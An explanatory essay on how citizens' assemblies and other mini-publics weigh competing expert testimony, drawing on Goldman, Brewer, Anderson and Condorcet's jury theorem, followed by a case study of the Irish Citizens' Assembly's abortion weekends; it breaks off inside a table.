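# Citizens' assemblies and deliberative panels as judges of competing expert testimony

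## What a citizens' assembly is and how it hears experts

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually between about 50 and 200, who learn about a public question over several weekends, discuss it and vote on recommendations to a government. It is usually the longest and most elaborate kind of mini-public, which is researchers' term for any group of laypeople that studies an issue, discusses it and reports. Organisers usually pick the members of a mini-public by lottery, a method called sortition, and they nearly always adjust the draw so that the group matches the population on age, sex, region and similar traits.

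The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed such a body in 1989 and called it a "minipopulus", as Escobar and Elstub recount in *Forms of Mini-publics* (2017). Ned Crosby had already set up the first citizens' jury in the United States in 1971, and Peter Dienel had developed a German equivalent in the same decade. By 2020 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, had collected 289 cases comprising 763 panels, all commissioned by public authorities. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* sorts them into twelve models.

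Assembly members are laypeople by design. In *Experts in deliberation*, the facilitator Walker (2021) describes an assembly on transport in Greater Cambridge that excluded councillors, council transport and planning staff, and employees of organisations campaigning on the subject. So most of what a panel knows about a technical matter comes from the people and papers that organisers present to it. When those people disagree, members have to decide whom to believe or find a way around the disagreement. How well they do this is a separate question from how well they represent the public. The question would be much the same if the rival experts were AI systems giving officials opposite advice.

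### From the question to the government's reply

The commissioning body normally sets the question, or at least its outline. *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), from the British research centre CAST, describes this as common in Europe's national climate assemblies, which generally have 100 to 150 members. In *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, Chwalisz sets out the OECD's guidance that the question should be neutral and in plain language. The RSA, a British charity, advises organisers to avoid yes-or-no questions and to leave room for a range of trade-offs.

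The wording of the question also determines which experts are relevant. Citizen Network's *DIY Democracy*, a guide to running juries, contrasts asking how best to stop poverty with asking how much to increase benefits by. An economist who thinks benefits are the wrong tool has far more to offer a panel on the first question than a panel on the second. The preference for open questions also means that panels seldom have to declare one expert right and another wrong, since they can often write a recommendation that both could accept.

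Organisers then choose members by a two-stage lottery. They typically post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations to random addresses, then draw a second sample from the people who accept, chosen to match the population's profile. Democracy Technologies' *Doing deliberative democracy right* reports that a youth forum in Barcelona sent 20,000 letters, received 1,600 replies (8%) and selected 99 members. The second draw can correct for age or district among those who replied, but it can't make them typical in their willingness to give up their time, and Escobar and Elstub accept that assemblies are not strictly random samples. Organisers sometimes also balance the group on attitudes to the issue.

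During recruitment, the organisers arrange witnesses, meaning anyone they invite to give evidence. Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly on how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050, gave this job to a few "Expert Leads". They drafted a programme and a list of speakers, took comments from an advisory panel and from staff at Parliament, revised the list and sent the invitations.

Each speaker there had five to ten minutes. After presentations, members talk at small tables, each with a facilitator whose job is to keep the discussion fair. *Standards for citizens' assemblies*, from Involve, another British charity, sets a maximum of nine members per facilitator, with seven as the tighter figure. Members usually work out their questions at these tables too. According to Climate Assembly UK's *Weekend 1 Panel 1 speaker briefing*, the members ranked their questions for each speaker,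 and the lead facilitators then read them out in two rooms over about an hour, asking for short answers so that they could fit more in. This is efficient, but it differs greatly from courtroom cross-examination because a facilitator asks the question, rather than the member who thought of it or an opposing witness who might know the weak point in the testimony.

After the hearings, members weigh the options, draft recommendations in their own words and vote. Recommendations usually pass by simple majority, and the final document often includes a minority report. The OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox* calls for the authority to respond to each recommendation with reasons, and Chwalisz wants it to promise this publicly and report on what it carries out. Governments usually have a duty only to reply and can reject the recommendations.

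### The formats compared

The sizes and lengths below are averages Česnulaitytė calculated from the OECD's cases. The column on witnesses combines her descriptions with those of Escobar and Elstub.

| Format | Members | Meeting days | Who picks the witnesses | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8, over about 11 months | Organisers, often with an independent advisory group; members can usually ask for more | Detailed recommendations, after a vote |
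| Citizens' jury | 34 (12 to 24 in the original American design) | 4.1 | An advisory committee compiles a list; jurors sometimes choose from it | Joint recommendations or a "verdict" |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | Members choose from a committee's list | A written report that members usually have to agree on unanimously |
| Planning cell | 24 per cell, often with many cells in parallel | 3.2 | Organisers, within a fixed programme of 90-minute sessions | One citizens' report that merges the cells' views |
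| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Organisers; members have no say in the design | Surveys of opinion before and after, with no joint decision |
| Citizens' Initiative Review (CIR) | 22 | 4.4 | The campaigns for and against a ballot measure appear for themselves, alongside independent experts | A short statement for voters, with the strongest points on each side |

Organisers use these labels less consistently than the table suggests. The assembly row rests on only six cases, and the OECD moved five processes named citizens' assemblies into the jury row because they worked like juries. In Britain, a run of poorly regarded citizens' juries around 2000 gave the term a bad name, which is probably one reason organisers there now call much smaller exercises "assemblies". By contrast, South Australia held a "citizens' jury" on the nuclear fuel cycle with more than 300 people. A finding about citizens'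 juries may therefore concern fifteen people meeting over two Saturdays or a group of several hundred, so it's worth checking the size and format.

The time and output columns matter most for judging experts. A member of a deliberative poll gets less than two days to take in a subject, while a member of an assembly gets nearly nineteen. Members of a deliberative poll can each come away believing a different expert, but members of a consensus conference normally have to produce a text they will all sign.

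### Who the witnesses are and who chooses them

Walker distinguishes three kinds of witness. Expert witnesses, often academics or public servants, give balanced information. Advocates, usually from businesses or campaign groups, argue for or against a course of action. Experts by experience, such as patients or service users, know the problem from their own lives. *Evidence in Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Curato, Farrell and colleagues, 2023) uses "evidence" to include expert information, advocates' arguments and personal testimony.

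The distinction between a neutral expert and an advocate is hard to maintain. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues point out in *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (2020) that witnesses decide for themselves which information is most relevant, and that experts can pick convenient statistics or misrepresent the work of scientific opponents. When organisers present a speaker as neutral, they also endorse that speaker. Their endorsement is a credibility cue, a sign that members can use to judge whether to trust an expert without understanding the subject. Members may not notice if the speaker has a contested view.

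Organisers try to limit witnesses' influence by defining their role narrowly. Walker's rule is that experts should be "on tap, not on top", meaning that they give their input and then speak only when members ask them to. Involve's *Generative learning* similarly requires witnesses to understand that they are there to support the members' discussion, not direct it.

Who chooses them is the more contentious matter, and the stakes are high, since the research that Roberts and colleagues review found that the information members receive shapes their opinions more than anything else in the process. They rank five ways of choosing, from the least to the most preferable:

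1. The commissioning body recommends the witnesses.
2. An oversight panel recommends them.
3. The members decide how the selection should work.
4. The members choose from a menu of willing candidates.
5. The members name the people they want to hear.

Carson and Schecter (2017) observe in *Choosing Expert Speakers* that when officials choose the experts, their own networks may not span the range of opinion, and that even if they choose fairly, the press and public will suspect that the choice was rigged. A committee of specialists does better but can still overlook relevant expertise. At a 1999 Australian consensus conference on genetically modified food, the lay members asked for an ethicist, a kind of expert the steering committee hadn't thought of.

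Carson and Schecter admit that the top of the ladder has problems too. People new to a subject don't know what they don't know. If they can choose freely, they may ask for celebrity experts from the media, or for experts who will confirm what they already think. The South Australian jury's session to rank its preferred speakers was long and somewhat chaotic. Letting members choose makes a process look fairer and probably makes it harder to rig. Whether it also helps them tell a sound expert from an unsound one is unclear, and Roberts and colleagues report that little is known about which techniques help participants weigh evidence. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts, 2022) found no detailed and transparent account of how organisers had identified and selected their experts, which makes the question hard for outsiders to investigate.

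Guidance on keeping evidence balanced mostly relies on committees. Involve wants evidence to be "balanced, accurate and comprehensive", and has an advisory group check that it is. Climate Assembly UK's advisory group came from organisations with a broad range of political standpoints, and commented on the speakers, their briefs and the questions put to members. Carson and Schecter would like a contrary viewpoint for every speaker, but they list how to achieve this as an unsolved problem.

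Balance can conflict with accuracy. If nineteen specialists in twenty agree, hearing one speaker from each camp gives members a false picture of the field, but hearing nineteen against one will look rigged to the dissenter's supporters. A committee of stakeholders is well placed to notice a missing viewpoint but less able to judge how much support it deserves. Balance also depends on both sides taking part. When drinks and packaging companies withdrew their speakers at the last moment from an Australian jury on container deposits in 2000, the organisers told the experts on the other side to stay away too and gave the jurors a library of documents instead.

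Even in a balanced programme, members may learn a great deal without ever hearing two experts give opposite answers to the same question, because many processes ask most of their witnesses to explain different parts of the subject. Some designs do include opposing sides. Three juries on wind farms in Scotland in 2013 and 2014 each heard one neutral witness, two in favour of the farms and two against, and the CIR panel hears from both campaigns. Such cases bear most directly on how laypeople handle rival experts.

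### Facts, forecasts and values

Experts who testify before a panel may disagree about the facts, about what would happen, or about what matters more. In 2017 the South Korean government convened 471 citizens for a three-day deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. They recommended resuming, and the government did so. Such a decision can involve all three kinds of disagreement. How often faults have shut down the country's existing reactors is a question of fact. What electricity would cost in ten years if nobody finished the new ones is a prediction. How much extra households should pay to avoid a small chance of a serious accident is a question of value, and engineers who agree on every number can still answer it differently.

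Only the factual and predictive questions have answers that can turn out right or wrong. People tend to praise panels whose conclusions they like, so a supporter of nuclear power may think the 471 Koreans showed good judgement, while an opponent may think they were misled. Neither reaction is evidence about whether the panel understood the safety record or believed the better forecast. A panel can reach a decision that suits its values while believing several false things, or get every fact right and recommend something that half the country rejects. To learn whether a panel judges experts accurately, researchers have to identify the claims that can be checked and see which of them the members accepted.

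One response is to keep panels away from such claims altogether. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, whose argument Roberts and colleagues discuss, proposed that citizens settle the aims of policy while experts work out the means and the consequences. No lay panel would then need to choose between two forecasts. Roberts and colleagues reject this plan, mainly because citizens rightly care about means as well as ends and because it would give experts wide discretion without citizens' consent. They add that in fields such as climate research or genetic engineering, scientific uncertainty and political controversy are so closely linked that somebody has to judge conflicting evidence and values at the same time. These are good reasons to give citizens a right to scrutinise experts, but they don't establish that citizens who do so will pick the expert who is correct.

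Forecasts are hard to check even in hindsight, because people can observe only the results of the option a government chose. South Korea went ahead with its reactors, so nobody will observe the electricity prices it would have had without them. Panels can also decline to answer. In 2016, 48 residents of Wuppertal in Germany spent four days on a proposal for a cable car, listed the arguments for and against it, and recommended that the city carry out a thorough cost-benefit analysis and look into funding before deciding. That advice was probably sensible, but it included no forecast that could be checked later.

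## Whether a layperson can rationally choose between rival experts

### The novice and the two experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave this puzzle its modern form, which he calls the novice/2-expert problem. Two people who claim to be experts give incompatible answers, and a novice must decide which deserves more trust. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to judge the experts by them, and won't have time to become an expert before deciding. A member of a citizens' jury who hears two hydrologists contradict each other is in roughly this position.

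Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds many true beliefs about a field and has the skill to find true answers to new questions in it. On this definition, a professor who has read everything in the field but is wrong about its main questions isn't an expert in the full sense. She may still have an excellent reputation, which a novice can see much more easily than whether she is right.

The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that laypeople's trust in experts is necessarily blind. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley thought that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is some reason not to. Goldman points out that this default doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, because the novice would have permission to believe each of them and can't believe both. The novice needs evidence about these two people in particular. A juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses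 didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each of them was really there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on intellectual experts and lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
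5. their past track records

Most of these are ways of judging the people who testify. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* contrasts this approach with trying to settle the issue for oneself, which Goldman and his successors considered hopeless because experts' training gives them such an advantage.

### What a novice can observe

When two experts argue in front of a novice, most of what they say is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that someone outside the field can't check whether it's true. The novice can therefore rarely assess a conclusion by checking the premises and the steps, but can still watch how the exchange goes. If one expert answers every point the other raises, while the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably infer that the first knows more about the subject, even without understanding the answers. But the novice can't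 tell a good rebuttal from a bad one that sounds like a rebuttal. Quick, smooth answers are a still weaker sign of expertise, because a well-coached witness gives them too. Many mini-publics, including Climate Assembly UK, don't let members observe such an exchange, because facilitators put the questions to the experts.

Third-party appraisals are easier to find, since degrees, posts and prizes are usually public. Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, in which established members of a field certify a newcomer who has mastered the methods and accepts the facts they consider basic, so a credential is only as good as the field that awards it. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals have plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. Credentials also can't help a layperson choose between two experts who both have them. Researchers have used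 mock juries to test how far credentials sway jurors in practice.

An expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out about her. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Knowing who paid for a study is therefore useful to a novice, even if she knows nothing else about it. It doesn't show which studies were wrong, though, since companies might prefer to sponsor research on drugs they already expect to do well. Comparing interests also helps less when both experts have something to gain. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole discipline shares, such as a habit of overstating results to outsiders to protect its funding. A novice who compares two members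 of that discipline won't see any difference between them in this respect.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for choosing between experts. Novices who can't judge a claim when it is made can sometimes check it later, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to verify at another. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, people who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether an engineer has fixed it. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right, when there were thousands of possible wrong answers, almost certainly knows something about the subject. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can vouch for others, including the people they train.

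In practice, an expert's track record is hard to obtain. Goldman concedes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how a witness's earlier opinions turned out. Many policy experts may have little record to check, since the consequences of a policy can take decades to appear. Track records are most useful where results come often and quickly, as in weather forecasting and much of engineering, and much less useful in a dispute about the long-run safety of a nuclear waste store.

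### Why experts who copy one another add no evidence

A novice can also count how many other experts side with each of the two. This is usually sensible if nearly everyone in a field agrees with one of them, but a larger number of supporters doesn't always add evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Hearing the same claim from a hundred followers gives a novice no more reason to accept it than hearing it from the guru.

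He shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a degree of belief when new evidence arrives. Let H be the disputed claim, say that a certain chemical causes cancer. When the novice learns that expert X believes H, she should multiply her odds on H by this ratio:

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

If, for example, X would believe H with probability 0.8 when H is true and 0.2 when H is false, the ratio is 4. A novice who began with even odds on H would have odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%, after learning that X believes H.

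Then she learns that a second expert, Y, believes H as well. She should multiply her odds again, this time by:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

If Y is as accurate as X and reached her view separately, this ratio is also 4. The odds rise to 16 to 1, and the probability to about 94%. If Y simply copies X, she will believe H whenever X does, whether or not H is true. The ratio is then 1, and the novice's probability stays at 80%, however many copiers there are.

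Y needn't copy every time for this to happen. If she follows X 40% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, which is again 1. Partial independence gives some of the benefit. If Y copies X half the time and otherwise works the answer out separately, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and the probability rises from 80% to about 86%.

When several experts agree, a novice should care whether the others would have noticed if the first had been wrong. They might have run their own experiments, or they might have checked the first expert's reasons for flaws she had missed and ended up agreeing. Goldman counts agreement reached through such scrutiny as evidence even though it isn't fully independent. Where opinion is more evenly divided, a small group of careful, independent experts can outweigh a larger group who all rely on the same leaders. Goldman says he would not favour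 creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists. Two AI advisors built on the same model would similarly count for less than two separate opinions.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume experts' opinions are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, since people who work in one field very often learned from the same third person. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that non-independent opinions can sometimes add evidence, and that Goldman's formal argument to the contrary depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic above does assume that the novice already knows how reliable X is. If she doesn't, learning that discerning people have chosen to follow X could reasonably raise her opinion of X. That is a reason for caution about giving copied opinions no weight at all, but it does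 little to justify simply counting the experts on each side, because the novice would still have to know that the followers chose carefully.

### Brewer's sceptical case

Goldman describes his own conclusion as mixed. Three years earlier, in 1998, the legal scholar Brewer had reached a much more pessimistic one in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*. Brewer asks the reader to imagine that mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and that someone proposes to settle it by having about twelve non-mathematicians listen to both sides and decide. Nobody who cared about the truth would choose this method, and Brewer argues that American courts use something disturbingly close to it.

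His argument proceeds by elimination. Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, sets out the four methods that Brewer considers for a judge or juror who isn't a scientist:

- **Second-guessing the expert directly.** Brewer dismisses this quickly, because the juror lacks the knowledge to do it.
- **General rules of reasoning.** A juror can notice when a witness contradicts herself, but few scientific errors are so plain. A mistake in handling complex statistics would probably go unnoticed.
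- **Demeanour.** There is no reason to think that a persuasive manner has any particular connection with having good grounds.
- **Credentials.** A juror needs to know which credentials matter, and can learn this only from other experts, whose own standing then needs checking, and so on. Even if people agree to stop somewhere, the two sides' credentials often match.

Brewer considers matching credentials the more serious problem and calls it underdetermination. He concludes that when the experts are sincere and about equally well credentialed, a non-expert choosing between them will on average do no better than a coin toss.

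Brewer objects to arbitrariness as well as inaccuracy. A court that tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red might be right about half the time, but nobody would accept its verdicts, because it had no reason for them. Brewer holds that the rule of law includes a norm of "intellectual due process", which forbids such arbitrary findings. He would give the decision to someone with both legal authority and a grasp of the basic tools of science, a standard that no randomly selected panel could meet.

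Some evidence supports the claim that educated non-scientists don't understand scientific method well. Dillon describes a survey in which Sophia Gatowski and colleagues questioned 400 American state judges. About 88% of the judges said that falsifiability, meaning whether a test could prove a claim wrong, was a useful guide to the reliability of evidence, but only 6% clearly understood the idea. Similarly, 91% said that error rates were useful, but only 4% clearly understood them.

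The coin-toss conclusion is still stronger than the argument for it. It applies only when the experts are honest and their credentials match, which removes two of the clues a juror could use. Brewer's four methods also omit checking a track record and asking how many independent experts agree. Whether people do better than chance is partly an empirical question. Even if a philosopher shows that a confident manner doesn't guarantee knowledge, someone still has to measure whether confident witnesses are right more often.

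However, Brewer's conditions are common. Lawyers look for witnesses who will support their side, and *Trials & tribulations*, an essay on science in the courts, quotes the US Supreme Court's 1858 remark that opposite expert opinions "may be obtained in any amount". Organisers of mini-publics don't have a case to win, but their efforts at balance can have a similar effect. If they pick two professors of equal standing, one for each side, participants can't use credentials to tell which one is right.

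### Anderson's accessible criteria

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) claims that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can judge whom to believe on a scientific question, and she offers criteria for doing so. Her argument works as a reply to the sceptic, though she doesn't mention Brewer or Goldman.

A layperson should check each expert's expertise, honesty and responsibility. For expertise, Anderson ranks people on eight levels, from laypeople at the bottom, through scientists in other fields, to researchers in the field and then its leaders. The weight given to someone's testimony should rise especially sharply once they publish regularly in the field's peer-reviewed journals. Signs of dishonesty include money from someone with a stake in the answer, earlier plagiarism or faked data, selective use of statistics,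 and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Irresponsible experts avoid peer review, hide their data or go to the press before making their case to other specialists.

Anderson also wants laypeople to notice when someone stops engaging in rational discussion. In her example, a man who denies evolution says that no fossils show a transition between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged hoofed animal to the modern whale, and the man repeats his claim. A listener who knows no biology can tell that he hasn't replied. But if he had said, falsely, that two of the animals were reptiles, his answer would have had the form of a reply, and by Anderson's own account the listener couldn't have faulted him on this test. Laypeople can therefore use the test to detect careless opponents but not well-prepared ones, which was also the weakness of Goldman's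 suggestion about unanswered arguments.

After checking individual experts, the layperson should find out whether the trustworthy ones agree. Anderson recommends looking for reviews of the published literature, surveys of specialists and statements by scientific academies. She tried this on global warming in April 2010, using only the first few results of a Google search and their prominent links. Wikipedia led her to a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change said that human activity was a significant contributor. Wikipedia also led her to a petition against the consensus with 31,072 signatures. Of the signers, 3,697 claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. When *Scientific American* contacted a random sample of 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher.

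This shows only that laypeople can judge between experts in an easy case. The philosopher Michael Fuerstein objected that not all scientific claims are so clear-cut, and that a similar search on supply-side economics, the theory that tax cuts can pay for themselves, produces jargon and no clear reports of a consensus. Anderson replied that knowledgeable citizens ought to write the missing summaries. Perhaps they should, but she thereby concedes that laypeople can use her criteria only after someone else has written them. For a mini-public, the organisers could write the summaries.

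Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement when experts haven't reached a consensus. She and Brewer therefore disagree less than they seem to. Anderson shows that laypeople can find the right side when nearly all the specialists are on it, and Brewer argues that they can't when the two sides look equally good. A panel may face either situation, and two opposing speakers look much the same in both. Suspending judgement is also harder for a panel than for a private citizen, because a panel usually has to make a recommendation by a deadline.

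Cheng, in *The Consensus Rule*, proposes that American courts make the task easier by asking jurors whether the scientific community believes that drug A causes disease X, rather than whether it does. A lay group can answer this with the kind of evidence Anderson recommends. The rule doesn't help a scientist who is right before her colleagues accept her view, but jurors would have had trouble recognising that she was right anyway.

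Anderson admits that people who can apply her criteria often don't. In an experiment she describes, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and impressive academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When the authors called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that they were trustworthy experts, against 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same authors called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second agreed. The credentials were identical in both cases, so people's values affected whom they counted as an expert.

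### Which judgements need expertise

As Dillon explains, the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans use "meta-expertise" for the ability to tell real expertise from false, and they distinguish two kinds of judge. An insider has at least some of the expertise she is judging and can examine what an expert says. An outsider relies on the ordinary social skill that people use to choose between politicians or salespeople, and looks at whether the expert behaves like a scientist, belongs to the right networks and has money at stake. Collins and Evans consider the outsider's judgement very unreliable, because people read too much into stereotyped appearances. They also doubt that reading can turn an outsider into an insider, since much of what specialists know is tacit and they learn it by spending time with one another.

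In *Discriminating Citizens*, Evans and Plows see a larger role for laypeople. They say that everyday experience lets people notice inconsistencies and vested interests, and ask whether evidence is credible, even with little understanding of the science. Some people also have local knowledge that outside experts lack. Residents near the Sellafield nuclear site in England interpreted official assurances about radioactivity in light of the accidents and alarms they had lived through. But Evans and Plows give "the MMR vaccine is dangerous" as an example of a conclusion people reach from their general beliefs about institutions, and that conclusion was false. Even well-founded distrust of officials may be a poor guide to whether a particular official claim is correct.

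They suggest dividing a decision into a technical phase, which should produce reliable knowledge, and a political phase, in which citizens choose what to do. They want the technical phase to include experts without scientific qualifications, and think the best-known cases of laypeople correcting scientists actually involved such experts. The sheep farmers and AIDS activists who challenged official science had specialist experience that the scientists had failed to recognise, so they weren't typical members of the public. Typical citizens belong in the political phase, and Evans and Plows favour citizens' juries as a way to involve them. This resembles Christiano's proposal to leave the means of policy to experts, and has the same gap. If the technical phase ends in disagreement, the jurors still have to decide whose facts to rely on.

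### What a group adds

All of these arguments concern one person judging alone, whereas a mini-public reaches its conclusions as a group. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. His jury theorem assumes that:

- there are two possible answers, and one of them is correct
- every member has the same probability p of choosing the correct one, and p is greater than one half
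- members' errors are independent, so that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely
- everyone votes for the answer they believe to be correct

For an odd number of members n, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up the terms for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of members who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. With three members who are each right with probability 0.6, the chance that all three are right is 0.216 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. In a group of 25 such people, the majority is right about 85% of the time, and in a group of 99, about 98%, approaching 100% as the group grows.

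The theorem covers only questions with a correct answer, so it doesn't apply to a choice between values. Its result also depends heavily on p, each member's chance of being right. If Brewer is right that each member might as well toss a coin, p is 0.5 and a majority of any size is right half the time. If p is below 0.5, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right.

The independence assumption is the least realistic one for a mini-public, since its members all hear the same witnesses. Suppose that in one hearing out of five, misleading testimony lowers every member's chance of being right from 0.6 to 0.4. Perhaps the organisers missed an important critic, or a speaker they presented as neutral had a contested view. In those hearings, the majority on a panel of 99 is right only about 2% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 79%.

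| Members | Majority right if no hearing misleads | Majority right if one hearing in five misleads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% |
| 15 | 79% | 67% |
| 25 | 85% | 71% |
| 99 | 98% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

In this example, no panel, however large, can be right more than 80% of the time. Large panels lose accuracy mainly because their members tend to be wrong at the same time. A single member is right 56% of the time overall, and if 99 people with that accuracy made their errors independently, the majority would be right about 88% of the time.

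With these invented numbers, expanding a panel from 25 members to 99 raises its accuracy from 71% to 79%. Keeping 25 members and halving the share of misleading hearings to one in ten raises it to 78%. Better selection of witnesses may therefore improve accuracy about as much as adding 74 people, and could well be cheaper. Organisers can't detect misleading testimony from the size of the winning majority, because a panel of 99 will typically split about 60 to 40 whether the testimony was sound or misleading.

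### What discussion can add and what it can spoil

Unlike Condorcet's voters, members of most mini-publics talk to each other for days. Discussion can raise each member's chance of being right because people notice different things. One member may notice that a toxicologist never answered a question about dosage, another may look up who funds her laboratory, and a third may have worked at a water company and know how operators take the samples.

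Talking to people with different values may also reduce the bias found in Kahan's experiment. Anderson cites work by James Fishkin and Robert Luskin on deliberative polls, whose participants often changed their opinions in ways that reflected the information they received rather than the groups they belonged to. She contrasts this with discussion among people who already agree, which tends to make their views more extreme. Selection by lottery should help, since it brings in people from both sides of most disputes. But Anderson calls her suggestions speculative, and changing opinions to reflect the information provided only improves them if that information was good.

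Discussion can also leave a panel with fewer independent opinions. Imagine that 25 members sit at five tables, and everyone at a table adopts the view of its most confident speaker, who is no better informed than the rest and is right with probability 0.6. The panel then has five independent opinions instead of 25, and its majority is right about 68% of the time, down from 85%. To make up for this, discussion would have to raise the accuracy of each table's view to about 0.71. That could happen if members examine each other's reasons, but not if they go along with a retired doctor because she sounds confident. Goldman said that agreement based on examining reasons still counts as evidence. Officials or voters who plan to rely on the result can't tell from the final vote alone how members came to agree. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to the public deferring to mini-publics in either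 case.

Misleading testimony is harder to correct through discussion. When members have all heard the same one-sided presentation, discussing it can make them more confident in it. A member with relevant experience or a new witness has to bring in outside knowledge. This is a reason to let members request more witnesses partway through, once they have heard enough to know what is missing.

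## Expert testimony in the Irish Citizens' Assembly

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 is among the most influential mini-publics. It also left a fuller record of what experts told a lay panel than most mini-publics did, because the organisers streamed the public sessions and published the speakers' papers. Ninety-nine citizens took part, and Mary Laffoy, a former Supreme Court judge, chaired the meetings. The Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, gave the assembly five subjects: abortion, population ageing, climate change, the running of referendums, and fixed-term parliaments. According to Climate Home News' *Ireland's world-leading citizens' climate assembly*, the members met on twelve weekends between October 2016 and April 2018.

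The assembly's membership changed over that time. In *Climate change communication and public engagement in interpersonal deliberative settings*, Muradova, Walker and Colli (2020) count 152 citizens who joined at some point, with 83 attending the first of the two weekends on climate and 80 the second.

Laffoy made the final decision on which witnesses to invite, with help from a secretariat of civil servants and an expert advisory group. For the abortion topic, the advisory group consisted of a medical lawyer, two constitutional lawyers and two obstetricians. Members said in feedback sessions what they wanted to learn about, and Laffoy planned later weekends partly around their requests. For climate change, a steering group of Laffoy and members elected by their fellow members influenced the choice of speakers. An adviser told Muradova and colleagues that the organisers looked for a balanced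 range of perspectives and for good communicators.

A typical session began with the experts' presentations. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, members then talked in private at tables of seven or eight, each with a facilitator and a note-taker. Each table drew up questions, and the experts answered them in public. Cameras recorded the presentations and the answers, but nobody recorded the table discussions, where members presumably did most of their weighing of the testimony.

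### The abortion weekends

In 1983, Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution as Article 40.3.3. It recognised the right to life of "the unborn", with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother (reproduced in Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). The Citizens' Assembly spent four weekends hearing evidence on the amendment and a fifth voting. Its summary for members lists every speaker (Citizens' Assembly, 2017).

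The first weekend, in November 2016, covered existing law and practice. Carolan, a constitutional lawyer, gave a history of the article. An obstetrician and a psychiatrist explained how doctors applied the law that allowed abortion when a woman's life was at risk, and two more speakers described crisis pregnancies and the services for them. An Oxford ethicist introduced members to moral reasoning without discussing abortion.

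Members asked for more information on several subjects, and in January two hospital consultants explained how doctors diagnose foetal abnormalities and care for the women affected. Two lawyers covered the Irish and international law on such cases. Members also heard their first pair of opposing speakers, on the moral status of the foetus. Helen Watt of the Anscombe Bioethics Centre argued the pro-life side, and Bobbie Farsides of Brighton and Sussex Medical School the pro-choice side.

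In February, again at members' request, speakers covered abortion in other countries, the experience in the UK, and rape. The chair told members that the two speakers on the care of rape victims would supply facts and wouldn't argue for an exception in the law (Laffoy, 2017, *Opening Speech by Chairperson*). A second pair of ethicists, Joan McCarthy and Dónal O'Mathúna, took opposite sides on women's reproductive autonomy.

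The March weekend began with presentations by three lawyers. Members had asked to hear from women affected by the amendment, so the organisers played recordings of six. The next day, 17 campaign groups and representative bodies each spoke for ten minutes and then took questions. Members had used a form to name the groups they wanted, and Laffoy made the final choice, aiming for balance. Eight groups broadly supported loosening the law, eight broadly opposed it, and the other was the Church of Ireland. The first session paired Doctors for Life Ireland with Doctors for Choice.

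### Where the experts were set against each other

Laffoy later told a parliamentary committee that members had heard from 25 professionals (Oireachtas, 2017). That figure matches the number of listed speakers who appeared before the campaign groups arrived. Only the four ethicists among them spoke as opponents.

| What members had to consider | Kind of question | Who addressed it | Did organisers schedule opposing speakers? |
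|---|---|---|---|
| How often foetal abnormalities occur and how doctors diagnose them | Fact | A foetal medicine specialist and a neonatal consultant | No |
| What care women receive when they have an abortion in the UK | Fact | The medical director of an abortion provider and a hospital consultant | No |
| What would follow in law from keeping, repealing or amending the article | Forecast | A barrister | No |
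| What moral status a foetus has | Moral | Two ethicists | Yes |
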